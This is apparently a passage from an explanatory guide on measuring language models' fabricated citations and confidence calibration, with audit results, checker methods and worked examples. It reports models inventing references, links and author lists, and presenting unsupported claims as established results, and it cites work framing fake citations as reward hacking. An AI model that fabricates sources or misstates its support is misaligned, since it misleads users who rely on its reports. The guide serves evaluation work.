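| The work exists but does not support the claim | A real trial of aspirin for headaches, cited as evidence that it prevents strokes | Read the relevant passage |

The watermarking and AugMix references come from published papers that Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked against databases.

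In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models cite a real work but get its details wrong. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. They counted a reference as verifiable if its title matched a real paper and an identifier, such as a DOI, led to that paper.

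| | Verifiable | Author list right, among verifiable | Everything right, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The three models found real papers about equally often, but Opus 4.6 got every detail right almost three times as often as Sonnet 4.5. Across all 26 models, verifiable references had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right author list only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically kept the real first author and invented the others, an error that a search for the title alone would miss.

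### Choosing what to ask for

Varying how well known the works are is a useful way to set the difficulty of a citation test. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) wrote 900 questions. A third ask for well-known works, a third for real works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third for works that do not exist, so any reference given for that last group is invented. To confirm that a work did not exist, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and dropped any question whose subject was too close to a real paper.

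Xu and colleagues demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references per reply, which left the models no way to decline. If a model may give fewer, it can leave out references in which it has low confidence, so a tester should report the number of real references as well as the share that were real. The prompt should also avoid sample references. Xu and colleagues named an example paper in each request, and in one field Grok 4 made most of its fake references from pieces of these examples.

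### Checking a reference step by step

Two large audits from 2026 used automatic checkers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from 10 models, and Xu and colleagues checked 331,809 from 13 models. A checker of this kind works as follows:

1. **Extract** each reference from the reply. A fixed output format helps, but one model that Xu and colleagues tested followed theirs less than half the time, so unreadable replies need their own count.
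2. **Parse** the reference into title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier. A language model can do this step, as in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which then leaves the matching to a database of papers.
3. **Query several databases**, because none covers everything. Naser used CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Xu and colleagues used DBLP, which covers computer science, then Google Scholar and finally a general web search.
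4. **Compare titles**, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A common measure of similarity is 1 minus the number of characters one must change, add or delete, divided by the length of the longer title.
5. **Set a threshold** using references known to be real. Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 because only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored that low, compared with 50.3% of those the models wrote. A 60-character title then passes with up to five changed characters.
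6. **Check a sample by hand**, from both the accepted and the rejected references. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of each. All the accepted ones were real, and 8 of the rejected ones were wrongly rejected.

A matching title shows only that the work exists. To find wrong details, the program also has to compare the other fields and check that the identifier leads to the same work. In the biomedical study, one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular paper but the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

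A language model without access to a database should not be used to check citations. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models to judge whether each of 100 references from published papers was valid. Half of the references were valid, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, but the models' average accuracy was 38%.

### How errors in the checker distort the rate

Naser's checker scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 or more counted as a match and 65 to 79 as a probable match. In the published rates, everything below 80 counts as invented. To test the checker, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each group. The estimates in the last column are extrapolated from those results to the whole set.

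| Score | References | Real, out of 75 checked | Estimated inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 40,529 | 75 | 0 |
| 65 to 79 | 16,939 | 71 | 903 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 | 10,800 |
| All | 69,557 | | 11,703 (17%) |

The models invented an estimated 17% of their references, compared with 42% according to the published figures. Most of the difference comes from the middle group, which the published rates count as invented although nearly all of it was real. A reference with the exact title but the wrong year and half the authors wrong would score about 70, so the 42% includes real works that the models described badly as well as invented ones. The 8 real references in the lowest group account for only a small part of the difference. They lower the estimate for that group by about a tenth, with a 95% interval for the error of 6% to 20%.

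The estimate may contain errors because a small language model did the checking. Naboulsi also used a language model with web access as a grader, and the grader got worse at finding works as the study went on, so it marked some real ones as invented. A tester can detect this decline by including references known to be real throughout the run.

Checker errors matter most when few references are invented. Xu and colleagues used the same 0.9 threshold on 2.2 million references in 56,381 published papers. The checker flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing them and found only 739 invalid, so 71% of the flags were false alarms, compared with 2% of flags in the sample of model-written references. The checker was not much less accurate on published papers, where it wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in a thousand. But almost all of those references are real,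 so even a few errors per thousand can outnumber the invented ones.

### What the two audits found

Naser asked each model for papers on 101 topics in four fields, making each request three times without web search. The published fabrication rates, which count probable matches as fabricated, range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If probable matches count as real, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and Kimi K2.5 has the highest. By field, the published rates were lowest in language processing and AI (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%), where fewer papers are free to read online.

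The models invented 74.1% of the references they gave when asked for recent advances, and 55.0% when asked for the most influential papers. The first rate is higher than any single model's overall rate, and the second is higher than all but one. These two kinds of request can't have produced all the references, because the rate across all models would then lie between 55.0% and 74.1%, and it is 42%. The appendix describes another kind of request, in which the model received a list of real papers and had to choose five. Naser does not explain the mismatch, but the rates for the models probably include these choices, while the rates for recent and influential papers cover only references from memory.

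Models rarely invent references when they choose from a list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), 11 models each received a list, and at most 1.2% of the references any model gave were not on its list. Including such choices makes Naser's models appear to invent fewer references than they do from memory, and the effect is larger for some models than for others. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references, about half as many as most of the other models, so choices from the lists probably make up a larger share of its total.

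Every model invented a larger share of its references when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Recent papers appear in fewer training texts, and some were published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the dates models gave their references, with 28% of those dated 2000 invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Xu's result could mean only that models put recent dates on the references they invent, so Naser's comparison, which changed the request, is better evidence.

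Naser also found no references in 3,030 replies to prompts that told the models not to cite anything, and concluded that requests for citations cause invented references. The result shows only that the models followed the instruction. Naboulsi's experiment is a better test. Asking for citations sharply increased invented references in open models that had been through chat training, but not in the three original models without it. The effect of asking was 47.8 points larger in the trained models. Part of the effect came from asking for a longer answer, but asking for citations still had a larger effect than asking for an equally long answer without them.

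In Xu and colleagues' audit, which covered 40 fields of computer science, the share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's small Hunyuan model. GPT-5's rate was 50.9%, far above the 11.4% that Naser reports for the smaller GPT-5-mini. The difference in method can explain this gap better than any advantage of the smaller model. Two models appear in both audits, and their rates show how much the results depend on an audit's design.

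| | Naser, probable matches counted as invented | Naser, probable matches counted as real | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |

A fabrication rate therefore means little without the prompt, the field and the matching rule.

### Results from current models

Both audits cover older or smaller models. The biomedical study by Topaz and colleagues includes models released up to May 2026. The five models from 2026 invented 35.3% of their references, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references.

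None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on scholarly references, but recent results are available from law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked models to decide Thai court cases and cite the relevant sections of law. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented 1 of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented 1 of 3,692. Measuring rates this low requires a nearly perfect method of checking whether each section exists. If the check wrongly rejected one real section in a thousand, it would count about six of Fable 5.1's citations as invented.

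These results may not carry over to scholarly papers. The sections of a law are numbered consecutively, so a guessed number often matches a real section, and the citation has no author list to get wrong. Relevance is a harder test than existence. Only 39% to 61% of the sections that the best models cited were among those the court relied on, although some of the others may also have been relevant.

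### What search changes

With web search, a model can copy a reference instead of recalling it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three models with search on 931 real papers. The models were given the papers' titles and authors and asked to write entries in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash together got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors.

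| Papers | All fields right | Page numbers right |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% |

The first column of figures is the share of individual fields that were correct. If search compensated for gaps in memory, the three groups would have similar scores. Most errors were missing fields, and the models invented only 1.8% of fields. The study can't show how often models with search invent whole works, because every request named a real paper.

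Looking up the publisher's record by its identifier, then having the model correct its entry in a separate step, raised the share of error-free entries to 78.3%. When the model searched and corrected in the same step, it introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 0.8% when the steps were separate.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from search. But they turned on search and step-by-step reasoning at the same time, and they turned on search through another company's service, which may not have activated the models' own search tools.

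Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, usually cite web links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links from two such agents and eight ordinary models with search. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and classed a link as invented if it had none. This applied to 3% to 13% of links, but the method can misclassify a real page that the archive never saved.

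The agents invented 10.7% of their links and the ordinary models 4.8%, but most of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models, so agents aren't necessarily worse in general. In a further test, three models could use a tool to check their links and replace the bad ones. The share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three, from as much as 16.0% for GPT-5.1.

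### Real references and unsupported claims

A working link or a matching title does not show that the source supports the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents that look for errors in legal citations. Most agents caught over 80% of the citations to nonexistent cases, but weaker agents caught only about half of the misquotations and misdescribed rulings, and no agent reliably caught wrong page numbers. To check whether a source supports a claim, a tester needs a person or a capable model to read the cited passage. The grader should see the passage itself, because a reference alone can sway it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) found that adding an invented citation to a true claim made all seven models tested more likely to respond wrongly, by 3 to 22 points.

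A reply can also avoid citation errors by citing nothing for its weakest step. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research problems. The checker matched 16 of the proofs' 22 references and could not resolve the other 6, and the audit confirmed none as invented. Yet all eight proofs failed, and each relied on at least one important claim with no valid support. One proof called a false statement "a fundamental result in constructive field theory".

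The sample is small, and the checker was lenient enough to accept a reference with an author's initials wrong. But the audit shows why a test suite that scores only references can pass a worthless answer. If the answers contain arguments, the tester should also count the important claims that have no source or proof.

### Repetition and agreement as signals

When a tester repeats a request, a model is more likely to repeat real references than invented ones. In Naser's audit, the checker confirmed 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs, and 88.9% of those it gave in at least two. Agreement between models was an even stronger sign that a reference was real.

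| Models that gave the title | Confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

If these figures include the requests that supplied a list of real papers, they overstate the value of agreement, because the models were choosing from the same list. But Xu and colleagues, who supplied no lists, also found that real references recurred far more often than invented ones. In GPT-5's replies, about half of the real references repeated a title already given, compared with 4% of the invented ones.

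Agreement between models favours famous works because many training texts mention them, giving every model many chances to learn them. Suppose each of three models has a 60% chance of naming a famous paper and a 5% chance of naming an obscure one, independently of the others. At least two of them will name the famous paper 65% of the time and the obscure one 0.7% of the time. Both papers are real, but the famous one is 12 times as likely to appear in a given model's list and about 90 times as likely to pass the filter. The papers that recurred most in the audit by Xu and colleagues were landmarks such as "U-Net", a paper on image analysis.

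The filter therefore works better for accepting references than for rejecting them. A single mention is a reason to look up the reference, not evidence that the model invented it. Models can also agree on a wrong reference because they learned the same error from their training data. For example, the garbled AugMix title appeared in 16 published papers, and several models could learn it from them. Agreement between models from the same developer is weaker confirmation, since they tend to cite the same works.

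### Recording confidence for each reference

None of these studies compared a stated probability for each reference with the result of a check. To do this, a tester can ask for a fixed number of references and, for each one, separate probabilities that the work exists, that all the reference's details are right and that the work supports the claim. A single question such as "How sure are you of this reference?" wouldn't specify which failure counts as a wrong answer. The results below, for 200 references, are invented.

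| Outcome | Right | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work exists | 188 (94%) | 96% | +2 points |
| All details are right | 130 (65%) | 93% | +28 points |
| It supports the claim | 150 (75%) | 92% | +17 points |

This model's confidence is a good guide to whether a cited work exists, but not to whether the user can copy the reference or rely on it.

The checker's errors also affect calibration. If a model invents 17% of its references and states an average confidence of 83% that they exist, its overconfidence gap is zero. A checker that reports 42% as invented would make the same model look 25 points overconfident. Before calculating the gap, the tester should correct the verdicts by hand, or at least estimate the checker's error at each confidence level.

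A tester who measures confidence by token probability should record the title's average separately, because predictable parts such as a journal's name raise the average for the whole reference.

Sampling agreement, the share of runs in which a reference appears, needs to be recalibrated on references the tester has already checked. A request for ten papers on a broad topic has hundreds of good answers, so a real paper may appear in only two of ten runs. Treating that as 20% confidence would make the model look badly underconfident. References from the same reply should be treated as one cluster when calculating the margin of error, because a model that has little information about a topic may invent the whole list.

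## Comparing confidence errors across failure categories

A model can look perfectly calibrated over a whole suite while being badly calibrated in every category. Consider a hypothetical suite with 200 questions in each of five categories, and a model that states the same confidence for every question within each category.

| Category | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
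| Counting | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| Recency | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Reversal | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Citation | 85% | 65% | −20 points |
| All | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The gap across all 1,000 questions is zero, but the average size of the five category gaps is 16 points. A pooled reliability table shows only part of this problem, because its row for 85% confidence mixes counting, arithmetic and recency. The model is right on 75% of these questions overall, so it looks 10 points overconfident, but it is 25 points overconfident on counting and 10 points underconfident on arithmetic.

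The pooled gap also depends on the mix of questions. Doubling the number of counting questions would make it +4 points, and doubling the number of citation questions would make it −3, although the model's behavior is the same in both cases. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) gives this dependence as one reason calibration alone is not enough to judge a model's confidence.

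Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a category. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined the open model Qwen3-8B's answers to computer security questions, after correcting its confidence by topic. The 87 answers with confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But for 34 of them, the model's written reasoning discussed several plausible answers, and only 50.0% of these 34 final answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. Mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

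### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, compares confidence across four categories of 50 private multiple-choice questions.

| Category | Sample question | Human tester's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | Someone puts a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, then turns the mug over onto a table. Where is the marble? | 92% |
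| Precise mathematics | Multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result. | 88% |
| Word lookup | Which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of a given *Harry Potter* book? | 56% |
| "Unknowable" | What colour was the kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026? | 28% |

Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. The prompt defined a probability of 25 as a random guess among the four options. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

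Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. The strongest models usually stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but were right much more often than that.

The researchers describe the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy. The last two columns below, calculated from the published results, therefore show the Brier score the model would get if its confidence always equaled its own accuracy, and the Brier skill score relative to that baseline.

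| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

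The two leaders have the same Brier score, but Gemini owes more of it to accuracy and Claude more to its confidence figures. The last five models are those that scored worse than the random baseline, which is 0.1875. That baseline is an unfair test of calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24 and fails. Two of the five models did better than a constant forecast, and only Flash-Lite did much worse. (In KalshiBench, Nel found that just one of five models had positive skill, but the scoring problem described earlier makes that figure unreliable.)

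The human baseline comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, and the researchers conclude that models can match or exceed the human baseline. But whether a single answer given at 80% confidence is right or wrong changes a 200-question Brier score by 0.003, which is more than the difference between the volunteer and the two leading models. The volunteer's reported accuracies are also inconsistent, since the four in the first table average 66% but the paper gives an overall accuracy of 70.5%. On ffrench-Constant's earlier web page, a human tester beat every model by a wide margin, but that version had 100 questions and used a different score, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress.

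If nobody could know the answers to the unknowable questions, accuracy should be close to 25%. The volunteer's 28% fits this, but the models did far better. The models may have general knowledge about the colours of kiosks in Madrid, or the writer of the questions may have tended to choose certain colours as the right answer. In either case, the questions were partly guessable, and the models' confidence was too low for how accurate their guesses were. A tester could make 25% the correct confidence by having a random number generator choose the right option.

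Refusals make the word-lookup results harder to interpret. Most cited copyright, and the scoring treats each one as a random guess at 25% confidence. The penalty for such a guess is 0.1875 on average, compared with 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of questions, so it may look more cautious than it was.

### Hard and easy question sets

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, the newest from 2025, on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They report mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

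| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| Judging ready-made answers | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LifeEval (life expectancy) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| Science trivia | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 points |

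Weighting these sets by their number of questions gives an average confidence of 81% and an average accuracy of 72%. This matches the published nine-point gap, but the two published averages cannot be reproduced from the published tables. The gap is also specific to this mix of questions, 40% of which are true-or-false trivia.

The models were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the two easiest, but which sets are hard depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with a stated confidence of 86%, while OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time with a stated confidence of 82%. The set of ready-made answers is less comparable with the others because its 52% is the share of supplied answers that were true, regardless of what the model did. The prompt also presented these answers as the models' own, which can raise confidence.

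LifeEval is designed to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question describes a person by sex and minimum age, such as a man who has lived at least 25 years. The model estimates the person's age at death and the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The answer key is a probability computed from US government life tables. For each age *i* in the model's range, the tester multiplies *S*, the chance that the person lives to age *i*, by *q*, the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. The products add up to the true probability:

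true probability = Σ *S* × *q*

Suppose a man is 98, the model guesses he will die at 99, and the allowed error is one year. If the chances of dying at 98, 99 and 100, for a man who reaches each age, are 30%, 32% and 34% (invented figures), the probability that the guess is correct is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.68 × 0.34 = 0.69. A model that states 69% confidence is scored as right regardless of when the man happens to die.

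When the estimate had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the best achievable score, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so the allowed error hardly affected its confidence.

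Some models may have memorised the life tables. An AI judge found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found strong evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, and that model's slope was also low, at 0.18, so memorisation can't fully explain the reasoning models' better results.

### How noise produces the same pattern

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and knew of it in people long before language models existed. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) reports that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) argues that random error in judgments can account for some of the effect.

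In the invented example below, a model answers 200 easy questions and 200 hard ones, with a 95% chance of being right on each easy question and 55% on each hard one. It correctly identifies a question's difficulty only half the time. Otherwise, it outputs its overall average accuracy, 75%, as its confidence.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, recognised as easy | 95% | 95 |
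| Easy, not recognised | 75% | 95 |
| Hard, not recognised | 75% | 55 |
| Hard, recognised as hard | 55% | 55 |

This model is perfectly calibrated at every confidence level, including 75%, where 150 of its 200 answers are right. But its mean confidence is 85% on the easy questions, where its accuracy is 95%, and 65% on the hard ones, where its accuracy is 55%. It therefore looks 10 points underconfident on the easy questions and 10 points overconfident on the hard ones. Both gaps arise because its confidence only partly reflects question difficulty, not because it is biased towards high or low confidence.

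Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe two further causes, one of which is the limited range of the scale. A figure that should be 99% can be far too low but at most one point too high, so random error lowers average confidence on easy questions and raises it near the bottom of the scale.

The other cause is luck in the measured accuracy. If four sets of questions all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the model states 75% confidence throughout, chance might produce scores of 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The sets with low scores then look both harder and overconfident, because difficulty and overconfidence are both calculated from the same score. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for these two causes in studies of two-choice general-knowledge questions, the hard-easy effect in people almost disappeared.

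Luck can't explain the confidence errors on LifeEval, because its difficulty and true probabilities come from the life tables. Incomplete information about difficulty is also an unlikely cause, since every question includes the allowed error. The limited scale may explain part of the overconfidence on the hardest questions, but a slope near 1 means a model largely ignored the allowed error. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports more general evidence of noise, with models giving lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time.

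*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) tested four models on 24,000 questions in total and concluded that weaker models are more overconfident. This conclusion depends heavily on Kimi K2, which was right 23.3% of the time at a mean confidence of 95.7%. But Kimi K2 scored only 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%, so the scoring program probably misread its answers. For two other models, the published spread of confidence is larger than is possible on a scale from 0 to 100.

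### Testing for a fault in one category

In the suite at the start of this section, the model is 25 points overconfident on counting. This does not by itself show a special problem with counting, because a model that stated 85% confidence on every question would have nearly the same gaps in four of the five categories.

| Category | Gap if confidence were always 85% | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | +25 points | +25 points |
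| Recency | +15 points | +15 points |
| Citation | 0 points | −20 points |
| Reversal | −5 points | −10 points |
| Arithmetic | −10 points | −10 points |

Only citation clearly departs from the pattern. The developer may have trained the model to be cautious about references, for example.

To check the counting result, the tester can compare the categories at equal difficulty by adding digits to the arithmetic items until accuracy falls to 60%. If the model's stated confidence on these items is still about 85%, its confidence responds too little to difficulty in general. If it drops to about 62%, the model's confidence adjusts to difficulty in arithmetic, and the fault is specific to counting.

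The tester should choose the matching difficulty levels on one half of the items and measure the gaps on the other half. Otherwise, if the model scored low at some level by chance, that level would look hard and the model would also look overconfident there. The comparison is easiest for categories whose difficulty can be finely adjusted, such as counting and arithmetic. It is harder for citation, where the tester can adjust difficulty only roughly, by choosing more or less famous works.

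### Choosing a confidence threshold

A user can use the confidence record to decide which answers to accept without checking. Suppose a check takes time *c*, an unnoticed error wastes time *L*, and the answer has probability *p* of being correct. Accepting it unchecked is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*, or when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. With a three-minute check and an error that wastes an hour, the threshold is 95%.

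This works only if the stated confidence is accurate within each category. With a threshold of 80%, a user of the invented suite would accept every answer except the citations. About 79% of the accepted answers would be right, which is close to the target, but only 60% of the counting answers and 70% of the recency answers would be. The user would also check all 200 citations, even though 85% of them were right.

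In practice, one threshold can work very differently across tasks. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tested a model that grades other models' answers.

| Task | Accuracy at 70% confidence or more | Accuracy at 95% or more | Share of answers kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying an answer | 94.9% | 99.2% | 28.0% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 78.7% | 86.7% | 38.2% |
| Rating a reply | 46.9% | 69.3% | 1.7% |

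For ratings, almost a third of the accepted answers are wrong even at the 95% threshold. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) instead used confidence to decide when a question needs more than one attempt, and the best thresholds on its four question sets ranged from 0.20 to 0.80.

The tester can instead set a target accuracy and use data to find the confidence threshold that meets it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) takes the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers in one set of questions reach the target, then measures accuracy on a separate set. The separate set is needed because a threshold can meet the target on the first set by luck. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) shows that, with this rule, the risk of missing the target grows with the number of thresholds tried.

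A safer rule, from *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), requires the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate to be at or below the limit. This takes many items. If 2 of 50 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%, but the upper end of the Wilson interval is 13%. Even with no errors, a category needs 73 accepted answers before the upper end falls to 5%.

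### Recalibrating by category

Recalibration replaces the model's stated confidence with the accuracy it has achieved at that confidence level. To test a correction fairly, the tester fits it on half the items in each category and evaluates it on the other half. In the table, "one correction for all" ignores the category, so it changes every 85% to 76%, the accuracy of all answers given with 85% confidence in the fitting half.

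| Category | Stated | Right in fitting half | Right in held-out half | Gap before | Gap, one correction for all | Gap, correction by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 85% | 62% | 58% | +27 | +18 | +4 |
| Arithmetic | 85% | 94% | 96% | −11 | −20 | −2 |
| Recency | 85% | 71% | 69% | +16 | +7 | +2 |
| Reversal | 80% | 88% | 92% | −12 | −4 | −4 |
| Citation | 65% | 84% | 86% | −21 | −2 | −2 |
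| Average size | | | | 17 | 10 | 3 |

All gaps are in points on the held-out half. The single correction reduces the average error but increases the error for arithmetic. Correcting by category brings every gap to 4 points or less and lowers the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.139, compared with 0.154 for the single correction. With a threshold of 80%, the user would now accept arithmetic, reversal and citation answers, 91% of which are right, and check the rest.

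Fedorova and colleagues made a similar comparison on four real question sets. The figures are Brier scores on held-out answers from Qwen3-8B.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and features of the reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

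The single correction produced most of the improvement, and correcting by topic lowered the score by a further 7% to 23%. On three of the four sets, correcting only by features of the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, worked better than correcting only by topic. Testers who can see the reasoning should therefore record these features alongside the category.

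Small categories limit how detailed a correction can be. With 62 of 100 counting answers right, the Wilson interval for accuracy runs from 52% to 71%, so the corrected figure could still be about 10 points off. Splitting those 100 answers among many confidence levels would leave too few at each to estimate its accuracy well.

Recalibration also helps less in categories with a low AUROC, because the user still can't tell from the confidence scores which answers to check. This limitation may matter more for knowledge than for reasoning. Tao and colleagues found that AUROC was on average over 10% higher for subjects such as mathematics and physics than for subjects such as law and history.

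### When a correction stops working

A suite contains unusually difficult questions, so a correction fitted on it may be too severe for ordinary use. If the accuracy in a category changes from *a* to *b* only because the mix of questions changes, a tester can adjust the corrected confidence without refitting everything. The method, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), works with odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

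new odds = old odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*a*/(1 − *a*)]

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the odds of a right answer fall from 4 to 1.5. A confidence of 90% has odds of 9, which the formula adjusts to 9 × 1.5/4 = 3.4, or 77%. The guide cites evidence that about 50 marked examples from the new source can restore most of the lost calibration. But the formula assumes that the spread of confidence stays the same among right answers and among wrong answers.

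A confidence correction can work less well when the style of writing changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction on ordinary text and applied it to the same text in capital letters. Capitalising the text lowered the model's accuracy from 68% to 50%. The original correction reduced the calibration error on the capitalised text from 0.260 to 0.169, while a new one fitted on that text reduced it to 0.116.

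A model update can do more harm, because accuracy and stated confidence may both change. Suppose a new version gets 95% of the counting questions right and still states 85% confidence. It is 10 points underconfident before any correction, but the old correction lowers the stated 85% to 62%, which makes it 33 points underconfident.

The direction of such changes is hard to predict. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared confidence before and after further training in 216 combinations of model, data and confidence measure. Calibration became worse in 112 of them, and in 43 the change was too large to attribute to chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used 40 examples graded by both old and new versions of AI judges to try to convert the old versions' grades into the new versions' grades. This modestly improved the match for Qwen models but worsened it for Gemma models. Although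 these were grades of other models' work rather than confidence scores, they show that a correction based on a small set of shared examples doesn't always work across versions.

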